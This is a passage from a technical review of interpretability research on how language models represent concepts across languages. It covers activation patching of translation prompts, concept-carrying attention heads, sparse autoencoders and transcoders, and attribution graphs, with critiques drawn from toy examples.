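Here m and n are the last positions of the source and target prompts, and j is the layer. The remaining layers run as usual. If something from the source prompt appears in the answer, the copied vector contained it and the later layers used it.

### The book and the lemon

Dumas and colleagues applied this to word translation in Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. In their main example, the source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, then gives the German for "book" and an opening quotation mark. The model should continue with "libro". The target prompt has the same layout, but with French words and Chinese translations. It ends with the French for "lemon", so the answer should be 柠檬.

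The two prompts differ in concept and in output language, so there are four possible answers: either concept in either language. For each one, the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin a suitable word, including synonyms. They left out pairs of concepts that had such tokens in common. Over 200 prompt pairs, the most likely answer depended on the layer of the patch:

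| Layer of the patch | Answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon) | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

The table shows the layer at which each piece of information reaches the last position. Up to layer 11, the vector there holds almost nothing about the translation, so overwriting it does not harm the translation. As a check, the researchers also patched in vectors from source prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, and these did no harm up to layer 11 either. From layer 12, the vector holds the output language, so the patch changes the output language to Italian. The concept is still at the position of the French word, and later layers copy it from there. From about layer 16, the vector also holds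 the concept, so the patch replaces both.

Neither prompt asks for "limone", so the model can combine the language of one prompt with the concept of another. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the two are independent, because at layers 12 to 16 the concept has not yet reached the patched position and so could not have been entangled with the language there. The "limone" stage was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that language and concept arrive closer together in those models.

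In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) checked the order with whole sentences. They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last vector from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they used the vector from a different sentence and the average vector over all sentences. In Gemma 3 4B, a patch at layer 16 could switch the output to English, but the controls did this just as well, so the switch didn't depend on the sentence.

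One layer later, the content began to matter. When both translation directions had the same target language, the vector from the matching sentence raised the chrF++ score, which measures overlap in characters and words, by 1.8 points, and a vector from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching vector rose from 22% to 71% between layers 16 and 17, while the vector from a different question left it near chance.

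Most other target languages appeared later still. To switch the output from Khmer to Chinese, Qian and Scherrer had to patch at around layers 22 to 24, and even then it worked for only 44% of sentences. Between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, it worked for 12%. The order was English, then content, then the specific target language, and it was the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. This may not contradict the early appearance of Italian in Llama 2, because well-resourced languages in Latin script also switched early in Gemma. The early English signal fits the finding in *Translation Heads* that Gemma falls back on English without its language heads. But the signal concerns the output language and does not show that the content itself is in English.

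### Independent or entangled

The "limone" result fits both H1 and H2, the two hypotheses that Dumas and colleagues wanted to tell apart. They describe both in terms of circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out one computation.

- **H1:** The model represents concept and language independently. It works out the output language, then the concept, and its last layers express the concept in that language. This takes one decoding circuit per output language.
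- **H2:** A concept is always tied to its language. The model identifies the input language and that language's version of the concept, then uses a translation circuit for this particular pair, such as German to Chinese. This takes one circuit for every ordered pair of languages.

H2 resembles the direct design in machine translation. H1 covers both the interlingua and pivot accounts, because it leaves open whether the independent concept is neutral or close to English.

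The first experiment never produced the fourth combination, the source concept in the target language, which would be the Chinese word for "book", 书. The vector at the last position encodes the language at an earlier layer than the concept, so any patch late enough to replace the concept also replaces the language. The researchers therefore patched the word being translated, replacing the vector at the last token of the French word for "lemon" with the one from the German word for "book". They did this at layer j and every later layer, because the last position seems to receive the concept over several layers, roughly 16 to 20.

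The model now answered 书 with high probability for every starting layer from 0 to 15. After layer 15, the last position already contains "lemon". A concept from a German prompt can therefore enter a translation from French to Chinese. Both H1 and H2 predict this, since under H2 the model could apply its German-to-Chinese circuit to the German concept.

### Averaging a concept over languages

The next experiment was meant to work under H1 and fail under H2. For each source concept, Dumas and colleagues wrote five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They averaged the five vectors at the last token of the word and patched the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. Under H1, the average of k such vectors is

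(1/k) Σ z(C, l_i) = z(C) + (1/k) Σ z(l_i)

The concept keeps its full strength, and only the language parts blend. Under H2, they argued, a mixture of five language-bound concepts may not correspond to any concept. The mixed input languages should also interfere with circuits that each handle one language pair. The probability of 书 should therefore fall.

Instead, it rose above the level for a single German source prompt. The same happened in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

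To check whether averaging five vectors helped only by reducing noise, the researchers averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that ended in the same word but began with different examples. This did not raise the probability, so the gain came from using several languages. They compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, since the other languages outweigh one in which the model misreads the word.

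They also tested whether the models could use an averaged vector to write a definition, not just a single word. They wrote prompts that list words with their definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and patched the averaged vector into the last word. The models then wrote a definition of the source concept. A separate language model scored how similar each definition was to those in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. Definitions from averaged vectors scored slightly higher than those from single-language vectors, and were comparable to or better than what the model wrote when given the word itself. Vectors from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well, so the representation isn't specific to translation.

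### What separate copies would do with an average

Dumas and colleagues conclude that the gain makes sense only under H1. Judging by the toy codes, that conclusion seems too strong. This objection rests on constructed examples, not on a finding from their paper or a measurement of Llama 2.

Averaging the English and French vectors for each concept gives:

| Code | Average for "cat" | Average for "dog" |
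|---|---|---|
| Additive | (1, 0, 1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Separate copies | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Swapped | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) |

With separate copies, a circuit that reads English concepts can subtract the second number from the first, which gives 0.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog". One that reads French concepts can subtract the fourth from the third and gets the same results. Both still identify the right animal, only at half the usual strength. (Transformer layers also rescale the vectors they receive, which would restore part of the loss.)

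Circuits that work in parallel could make up the rest. Averaging over five languages leaves each copy of "book" at a fifth of its strength. If five circuits, one for each input language, all add to the score of 书, each contributes a fifth of its usual amount, and the total equals that of one circuit at full strength. Such circuits could also produce the majority vote. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". If French is one of five languages in the average, all five circuits support "lawyer" and only the French one supports "avocado".

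Averaging would fail for the swapped code, where "cat" in French sits where "dog" does in English, because the averages for the two concepts are identical and no circuit could tell them apart. It would also fail for gated circuits that respond only to a signal above half its usual strength, because averaging five copies leaves each at a fifth of its strength. The experiment therefore counts against language-gated circuits and against copies that strongly interfere with one another. It doesn't rule out every form of H2, because averaging would still work if the separate copies had their own directions and links whose effects add up.

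The choice of languages further weakens the test. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word for "book". A model with a separate copy of the concept for each language could have used the Chinese copy to produce 书 without translating anything. The definition experiments avoided this overlap for English and French, but not for Chinese.

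### The averaging test during training

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the overlap and repeated the test at 26 checkpoints throughout the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model built mainly for European languages and trained on 4 trillion tokens. English made up half of the text for the first 90% of training and about a third after that.

The researchers built 256 pairs of source and target concepts, covering 398 different nouns, from a dataset with human translations. The target prompts required a word in English, Russian or Chinese. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

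For each translation direction, they averaged the source concept over all ordered pairs of the remaining languages, leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. For French to English, this left 42 pairs made from Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. Cantonese stayed in the average even when the answer was in Chinese. EuroLLM's developers did not list Cantonese as a training language, but the model translates it fairly well, probably because it is similar to Mandarin. The source languages therefore still overlap somewhat with the answer language when the answer is in Chinese, but not when it is in English or Russian.

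In most directions, the averaged vector produced the right word about as often as ordinary translation of the same concept, or more often. This was already true at early checkpoints. Vectors from English prompts performed similarly throughout training, so Körner and colleagues see little sign that concept spaces for single languages developed well before the shared one. However, their first checkpoint came after roughly 48 billion tokens. *Copy First, Translate Later* reports that another model of the same size began to translate words that share no tokens across languages after about 11 billion. EuroLLM could therefore have had separate copies of concepts for each language before its first checkpoint.

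The gains were largest for answers in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. The three languages rank in the same order by share of the training text, with Chinese at 3–4% and Russian at 2–3%. The input language of the target prompt mattered much less than in ordinary translation, because the patch replaces most of what the model has extracted from the input word. For the same reason, patching can easily beat ordinary translation when the model can barely translate from the input language. For example, EuroLLM's training data did not include Swahili, so patching a Swahili prompt replaces a word the model mostly fails to translate with a concept it represents well.

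As a control, the researchers took source vectors from prompts that only ask the model to repeat an English word. If the shared code were English, these vectors should work best. They did at first for English answers, though the average over other languages worked nearly as well. For Chinese and Russian answers, the average worked as well or better.

This is some evidence against a strict pivot, but it is open to two objections. The model could already have converted the Polish and Finnish words into English ones by layer 10, where the patch began. The comparison is also uneven, because the English vector came from one language pair and the average from as many as 42. In a further test on OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on an English corpus that probably contained some other languages by accident, the English vectors instead generally beat the average, especially early in training. How closely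 the common code resembles English therefore seems to depend on the training text, as the logit lens results for Japanese and Chinese models also suggested.

When another control used the same language pair for the source and target prompts, accuracy was no higher than in ordinary translation, and often lower for languages with less training data. So the gain again came from combining languages, not from patching itself.

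Native speakers then labelled the model's answers by hand and found that some of the gains came from replacing one correct translation with another. EuroLLM translated "avocat" into English as "avocado" without the patch and as "attorney", the expected answer, with it. For Spanish "mañana", the answer changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". The patch also reduced copying of the source word. French "tour" stayed "tour" in ordinary translation but became "tower" with the patch.

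Averaging over many languages emphasises the meaning their words share, which probably also explains part of the gain in Llama 2. The gain is therefore weak evidence for H1, because averaging would have the same effect if the model used parallel circuits. It is more important that averaged vectors work at all.

Even among the mistakes, the annotators found more partly right answers, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", than completely wrong ones. The averaged vectors thus often held the approximate meaning even when the model didn't produce the exact word. For the rarest words in French and Spanish, however, patching led to more errors than ordinary translation.

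### Attention heads that carry meaning

Patching the last position replaces everything there, so it can't separate the concept from the language once that position encodes both. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separates them by patching only selected attention heads.

They started from induction heads, which copy text token by token. If "ax" followed "w" earlier in a text, an induction head at the next "w" attends to that "ax" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. Such copying helps little with translation, because a word and its translation rarely have matching tokens. The French for "potatoes", for example, takes three words and several tokens.

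Feucht and colleagues therefore searched for heads that copy whole words. They put a word such as "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string. Just before the point where the word would repeat, they patched in the output of one head at a time and measured the probability of the word's *second* token. A head that raises this probability has presumably carried over more than the next token. They call the highest-scoring heads concept induction heads. These heads tend to attend to the end of a word, where earlier work suggests that models store its meaning.

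In Llama 2 7B, the researchers patched the last-position outputs of 80 such heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the word to translate in the source prompt meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Dumas and colleagues could not combine the source prompt's concept with the other prompt's output language at the last position, because they replaced the whole vector.

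A second group, function-vector heads, helps the model carry out the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Patching these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output language to English without changing the concept. But patching them from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one did not produce Italian. English may be easier to induce because it is the model's default. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function-vector head, so the two groups overlap.

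To find out which heads the model needs for translating and for copying, Feucht and colleagues ablated them, replacing their outputs with the average over ordinary text. They tested translation on lists of words to be put into English, excluding any word that began with the same token as its translation. Ablating the concept heads made translation much worse, but the model could still copy lists of nonsense tokens. It failed at copying nonsense when the token-copying heads were ablated, though it translated as well as before. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy.

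Llama 3 8B and OLMo-2 7B behaved similarly, but in Pythia 6.9B translation got worse in both cases. The results for the first three models are evidence against the idea that translation relies on copying common tokens.

The researchers selected the concept heads using names from an English dataset, yet the same heads carry concepts out of Spanish and Russian prompts. Models with an entirely separate circuit for each language pair should not share heads in this way. But shared heads could still carry a separate copy of a concept for each language, so this result does not settle whether the concept has the same form in all of them.

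### One vector for several translation directions

H2 also implies that translation itself is specific to a language pair. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* tested this with vectors that represent the task of translating. The researchers gave a model prompts from English into one other language, with the example translations in the wrong order. They then restored the normal output of one attention head at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs ā_h of the heads that helped most:

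v = Σ_h ā_h

They computed one vector each for translating English into French, German and Spanish, and added each vector to the residual stream in prompts without any examples. On average, each vector moved the correct translations of 120 English words up the ranking in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password" in Gemma 2 2B, the tokens that gained most came from Italian, French, Spanish and Russian. The translation directions also relied largely on the same attention heads. Of the ten most important, all the directions compared shared eight in Gemma 2 2B, seven in Llama 3.2 3B and six in Tiny Aya.

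If each language pair had its own independent circuit, a vector from English-to-French prompts should have little effect on translation into Japanese, so the common vector is evidence against that version of H2. It is weaker evidence about how the models represent concepts, because it promotes words in many languages at once and could be a general signal that switches on several separate circuits. Every translation direction tested started from English, so the experiment can't distinguish translation in general from translation out of English.

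The measure is also generous. A correct word that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement, even though the model would still almost never write it.

### Concrete nouns as an easy case

Most of these experiments move single nouns. Dumas and colleagues drew theirs from a list of 200 picturable words, and their main result for Llama 2 involves only 41 source and 38 target concepts, combined into 200 pairs. Feucht and colleagues used the same dataset for their translation patches. Körner and colleagues included abstract nouns such as "poverty", but no verbs, prepositions or articles. The patching results may not hold for prepositions and articles, because in some models these words seldom appeared in English first under the logit lens.

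Picturable nouns are probably the easiest case for a shared code, because languages largely agree on what counts as a lemon. Tests with these nouns also can't distinguish the interlingua account from the pivot account, since a translation from French to Chinese loses nothing if it passes through the English word "lemon". Testing concepts that have no English word would be more informative. Dumas and colleagues give the example of the German "Waldeinsamkeit", a feeling of solitude and connection to nature when alone in the woods, but they did not test it.

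Their definition prompts would suit such words. If researchers patched the vector for "Waldeinsamkeit" into a French definition prompt, a model that represented each concept as a single English word would probably define the word as loneliness or solitude. If the definition mentioned the woods, the shared code would have to contain more than the nearest English word.

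## Internal features that are active in several languages

The vectors moved in activation patching hold many kinds of information, and a single entry in a vector rarely corresponds to just one kind. To separate them, researchers train a second network that splits each vector into *sparse features*, which are directions that are mostly inactive, with only a few active at a time. Many features match something a person can name, such as French text or opposites. If one feature is active for both English "small" and French "petit", the model may represent the two words the same way. But the second network may also have merged two separate things into one feature, or split one thing into two.

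### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector x from the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, used this version:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

f = ReLU(TopK(z))

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores, here 128, and sets the rest to zero. ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder W_dec multiplies each feature's direction by its resulting score and adds up the results to produce x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. A feature is active, or "fires", when its entry in f is above zero.

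A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It reads the input of a feed-forward network and predicts that network's *output*, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the features a of one layer contribute to the feed-forward outputs y of that layer and all later ones:

a(j) = JumpReLU(W_enc(j) x(j))

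ŷ(j) = Σ W_dec(i→j) a(i), summed over all layers i ≤ j

JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero. Training adds a penalty on active features to the prediction error, so the transcoder learns to predict using few of them.

### How training can merge or split features

The toy codes show how much the number of shared features depends on the dictionary. In the additive code, "cat" is (1, 0, 3, 0) in English and (1, 0, 0, 3) in French. With separate copies, it is (1, 0, 0, 0) in English and (0, 0, 1, 0) in French.

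| Code | Limit on the dictionary | Possible features for "cat" | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Four features, two active per word | One for both languages, plus one per language | None |
| Additive | Four features, one active per word | One for English "cat", one for French "cat" | None |
| Separate copies | Four features, one active per word | One for English "cat", one for French "cat" | None |
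| Separate copies | Two features, one active per word | One for both languages | Half |

The second row shows a true interlingua, but the dictionary contains no shared features. Two features, one for "cat" and one for "English", would describe the English word just as well, but the limit on active features favours a single feature for English "cat". A dictionary trained to use few features can therefore miss a code that the languages share.

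In the last row, the model has a separate copy for each language, but the dictionary has only two features. One of them could fire for "cat" in both languages and write the average, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Merging English "cat" with English "dog" would lose just as much information, so a small dictionary doesn't necessarily merge words by meaning. But an extra training term that rewards giving translations similar features would favour the bilingual "cat" feature.

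### From features to an answer

An attribution graph shows which features led to a particular output. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first put the transcoder in place of the model's feed-forward networks. The replacement is far from perfect. In a test model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder produced the same most likely token as the original for only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms and keep the attention weights of the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, and each feature's input becomes a simple sum:

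edge from s to t = a_s × w(s→t)

input to t = the sum of all edges into t

Here a_s is the activity of feature s, and w(s→t) is how strongly its decoder directions affect feature t's encoder on this prompt. For example, a feature with activity 3 and weight 0.5 adds 1.5 to the input of t. Another with activity 2 and weight −0.25 subtracts 0.5, so t receives 1.0 in total. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

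The graph shows what information moved between positions but not why, because the attention weights are fixed. The corrected version could also reach the right output by a different mechanism than the original model. Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their case studies asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have the same outline:

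1. Features in the first few layers register the language from cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text.
2. Features for small size become active at the word "small". In the middle layers, features for antonyms become active at the last position.
3. Together, these activate features that promote words for "large" in several languages.
4. The language features help select the word in the right language.

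Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to remain in all three pruned graphs. So some features are active in three languages but contribute much to the answer in only one or two. These counts can't be used to estimate how much of the whole model is shared, because the 27 features come from groups already identified as multilingual.

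The researchers then replaced each part of the computation in turn:

| Part replaced | Original features | New features | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym, in the middle layers | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Small size, in early layers | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Language cues, in the first few layers | Cues for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

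Most of the patching experiments moved single nouns, but the operation swap moved an abstract relation, "synonym of". The relation came from an English prompt and also worked in French and Chinese, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for synonyms in each language.

But the swap required the synonym features to be six times as active as in their own prompt, though it began to work at about four times. A swap at high strength can succeed even if the model has no shared concept, as the toy code with separate copies shows. Suppose a dictionary has merged the two copies of each concept, so that its "dog" feature writes (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Removing "cat" and adding "dog", both at double strength, changes French "cat" from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0, 1), and the two French numbers are now those of "dog". Such merging is less likely with 30 million features, because the dictionary has room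 for a separate feature for each copy. The swap may instead have needed high strength because the chosen features capture only part of what the model uses. Together, the swaps are fairly strong evidence against separate copies for this prompt, but less conclusive than they first appear.

The graph also omits the most interesting step, the change from "small" to "large". The antonym features seem to cause this change by altering which tokens attention heads attend to, an effect the method can't trace. The only evidence for that step comes from the swaps. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

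English had a special role, mainly at the output. The shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English words than on words in other languages. Those words depended more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The features for an English quotation mark worked by double inhibition, suppressing features that would otherwise have suppressed the English word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is the default output, as *Translation Heads* also suggested for Gemma 3.

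To look beyond single prompts, they collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features fired anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed

overlap = features active in both / features active in either

For example, if 300 features fire in each of two texts and 200 fire in both, the overlap is 200/400, or 0.5. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. This comparison matters because features for full stops or formal prose fire in many texts whatever their content.

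The overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, most noticeably between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. A common alphabet can't explain the sharing within those pairs. The difference between the models suggests that larger models share more, but the comparison covers only two models. Their dictionaries were also trained separately, so some of the difference could come from one dictionary having merged or split more features than the other.

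### Five languages in different proportions

Anthropic has not published the proportions of languages in Haiku's training text, so the case study can't show whether the shared features depend on English being dominant. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They trained another model without English. The researchers trained the tokenizer and the transcoders on equal amounts of each language.

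They scored each feature f by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. Let A_l(f) be the number of 16-token sequences in language l in which the feature fires at least once. Then

p_l(f) = A_l(f) / Σ_m A_m(f)

H(f) = −Σ_l p_l(f) ln p_l(f)

H is the entropy of the distribution, and dividing it by ln 5 gives a score between 0 and 1. If a feature is equally active in all five languages, every p_l is 0.2 and the entropy is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 1.609, which equals ln 5, so the score is 1. If it is active only in Arabic, p is 1 for Arabic and 0 for the rest, so the entropy and the score are both 0. A feature divided equally between two languages scores 0.43. A feature with half of its sequences in French and an eighth in each other language scores 0.86, so even a feature with a fairly high score can strongly favour one language.

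Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that fire often. With every training mixture, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. In the model without English, which was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages, the average peaked in layers 5 and 6.

Features can therefore be shared across languages without English or any other dominant language. (The researchers use "pivot language" to mean the shared space, not one of the training languages.) The model trained on 90% English text could still be biased towards English, because the entropy score measures which languages a feature fires in, not whether its direction lies closer to English words than to Arabic ones.

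In a 4-layer model, all layers had similar scores, with no rise and fall. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. Four layers may leave little room for separate stages of reading, processing and writing. However, they trained the 4-layer models on translated short stories instead of web text, so depth was not the only difference.

They computed the score in two ways, either from the 100 sequences in which a feature was most active or from a large sample of text. If a feature fires in all five languages but slightly more strongly in French, most of its top 100 sequences could be French, and the first score would be too low. The second score tends to be too high for features that fire often. For example, if a feature fired on half of French tokens and a tenth of English ones, and tokens were independent, it would fire at least once in nearly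 every 16-token French sequence and in 81% of English ones, so the fivefold difference would almost disappear. Both scores rose and fell in the same way, so neither flaw is likely to have produced the pattern.

The two scores differed most in the earliest layers, where many features respond to a single token but also to unrelated tokens in other languages. The researchers attribute this merging to the limited size of the dictionary. These features count as multilingual even though they don't represent a common concept.

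The attribution graphs give some evidence that the middle-layer features represent concepts. When prompts listed the four seasons in any of the five languages, the models used groups of multilingual features in the middle layers. When predicting a preposition, they relied mostly on language-specific features, which is consistent with the logit lens results of Schut and colleagues.

The model trained on 90% English text failed when asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men". It did not activate a group of features about men and women that it used in most other languages. Strengthening this group and weakening the features that copy "men" produced the correct Arabic answer. The later layers could therefore use the shared features to write Arabic, although the earlier layers had failed to activate them. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked, so the test does not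 show that the features' usual level would be enough.

Shared features don't guarantee equal performance across languages. Arabic words break into more pieces, and the model uses the layers up to the fourth to reassemble them before it can activate features for their meaning.

### Late features that set the output language

In Harrasse and colleagues' graphs, a few features in the late layers largely determined the output language. Some fired on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. These late features depended largely on early features and the token embeddings, so information about the language reaches them from the start of the network.

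The researchers set the late features of one language to zero and added those of another, using the strengths those features have in a translated prompt. Words in the new language ranked considerably higher among the model's predictions, but the model usually produced exactly the right word only after further changes or a search for suitable strengths. English and other dominant languages had fewer such features, which again suggests that English is the default output.

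Some features fire on most tokens of a particular language, whatever the text is about. They are therefore consistent with a weak interlingua and are not evidence that the model has separate concepts for each language.

Harrasse and colleagues also report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to another language are specific to English too, and that this share rises as English makes up more of the training text. These figures conflict with their definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences it fires in are in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if each accounted for exactly half of those sequences, which is very unlikely for 77% of the features. The result would otherwise be evidence for convergence on English.

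### Firing together without being interchangeable

A feature can fire in two languages and still have different effects in each. In the English solution it might signal that a sum is about to end, and in the French one that a number has just appeared. The same strength may also mean different things, as when a value of 2 is normal in English but unusually high in French. Bogdanov and Huang tested for such differences by swapping the features' values between languages.

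They used five models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a set of 250 school mathematics problems. Each model solved every problem separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only problems that the model got right in all six languages. They then trained an SAE for each layer they studied and matched token positions by counting back from the end of each solution. At each pair of positions, they did the following:

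1. Find the features active in both languages. Their number divided by 128 is the shared fraction.
2. In one language, replace the values of these features with their values from the other language.
3. Leave everything else unchanged, including the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the probabilities of the next token after the solution have moved, using KL divergence.
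5. Divide the average divergence by the average number of shared features.

A low result means the values are interchangeable. For each layer, they also trained a second SAE with a contrastive term, which rewards the SAE for giving similar features to all tokens from the same problem, whatever the language. They counted the term as successful at a layer if it lowered the divergence per shared feature.

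| Model | Layers tested | Shared fraction, ordinary SAE | Layers where the contrastive term helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15–30 | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16–26 | 11% rising to 62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21–34 | 13–15% rising to 51% | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–20 | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11–27 | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |

Shared features were less interchangeable in the model that had more of them. In layer 15 of Gemma, 96% of the active features were shared, and exchanging their values changed the most likely next token 63% of the time. In layer 15 of Phi, 13.5% were shared, and the exchange changed the most likely next token 7% of the time. The exchange changed about 124 features in Gemma and only 17 in Phi, which explains some of the difference, but the divergence per feature was also more than seven times as high in Gemma.

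The difference between similarity and interchangeability is even clearer with the contrastive term. In Gemma, adding this term raised CKA between the languages' features by 0.25 to 0.41 but made the features less interchangeable at all 16 layers. At layer 25, the share of swaps that changed the next token rose from 18% to 52%. Training a different dictionary on the same model was enough to make its languages look much more alike, just as such a term would favour the bilingual "cat" in the toy code.

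The high shared fraction in Gemma may also have little to do with meaning. When the researchers took the values at layer 21 from a different problem, the divergence was slightly lower than with the same problem. A likely explanation is that most of the shared features are active on nearly any mathematics text.

Another possible cause is the scale of the vectors. Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on standardised vectors, with every entry rescaled to a similar range, but counted and swapped features using the raw vectors. If a few entries are much larger than the rest in Gemma, the SAE could select nearly the same 128 features for every text. A check with standardised vectors changed the counts of shared features. The contrastive term still helped in both Qwen models, but the result reversed at one of two Llama layers and both Phi layers. For Gemma, the check produced no valid swaps.

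The exchange can also give the wrong answer in either direction. It can make separate copies look interchangeable because it transfers only the *strength* of a feature. In the toy code with separate copies and a merged "cat" feature, that strength is the same in both languages, so exchanging it changes nothing, and the untouched remainder still holds the difference between the copies. The divergence is 0, the best possible result, even though the languages share no concept direction.

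Matching tokens by their distance from the end can also make a shared code look separate. Ten tokens before the end, the English solution might already be at the final answer while the Chinese one is still partway through an addition. Exchanging values between them would then disrupt the output even if both languages used the same code. A good control would exchange values between two different English solutions to the same problem. The same-language control used here exchanged each solution's values with its own, which can't change anything.

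Many of the most consistently shared features fired on the full stop or colon around the answer, or on the word for "is" that introduces it. These features reflect the format of a solution more than its mathematics. They might also explain some of the rise in Qwen, if its later layers are mostly preparing to write the answer.

### The two Llama results

Harrasse and colleagues also found the rise and fall in Llama 3.2 1B, where features were most multilingual in the middle layers, apart from a jump in the last layer that they suspect is an artefact of training the transcoder. Bogdanov and Huang found only 4–6% sharing in Llama 3.2 3B and concluded that its middle layers process languages through largely separate pathways. These results seem to conflict, but they measure quite different things:

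| | Harrasse and colleagues | Bogdanov and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Dictionary | Transcoder, predicts feed-forward outputs | SAE, reconstructs the residual stream |
| Text | General text in five languages | The model's own solutions to 60 problems in six languages |
| Unit | One feature across many sequences | The 128 active features at one pair of positions |
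| Question | Does it ever fire in other languages? | Does it fire at the matching position too? |

The unit alone could account for most of the gap. Suppose each of the 12,288 features in the SAE for Llama 3.2 3B fired at random on 128/12,288 of the tokens in each language. Every feature would be equally active in all languages and have the maximum entropy score, but only about 1% of the features active at an English position would also be active at the matching French position. The measured 4–6% is several times higher, but chance overlap would also be higher if some features fired more often than others.

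A feature for addition could be active in all six languages and still hardly count as shared if the solutions add their numbers at different points. The languages could therefore share pathways despite the low figure. A feature can also have high entropy while responding to different meanings in different languages, so the high entropy doesn't establish a common code.

The amount of text also differs. Of the 60 problems that Llama 3.2 3B solved in all six languages, about 70% were used to train the SAE and only nine were used for testing. An SAE trained on so few problems may learn features for particular phrases in particular languages, which would split a shared concept as in the second row of the toy table. To find out whether the two Llama models differ, researchers would need to train the same kind of dictionary on both models, using the same text, and compare features at words that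 are translations of each other instead of at equal distances from the end.

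## Changing or removing subspaces

Counts of shared features depend partly on the dictionary, which can merge two languages' features or split a shared one. Researchers can instead find a direction that controls, for example, whether a verb is singular or plural in one language, and change it while the model processes another language. If this has the same effect in the second language, and changing an unrelated direction does not, the model responds to that direction in the same way in both languages.

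### Learning a direction from pairs of sentences

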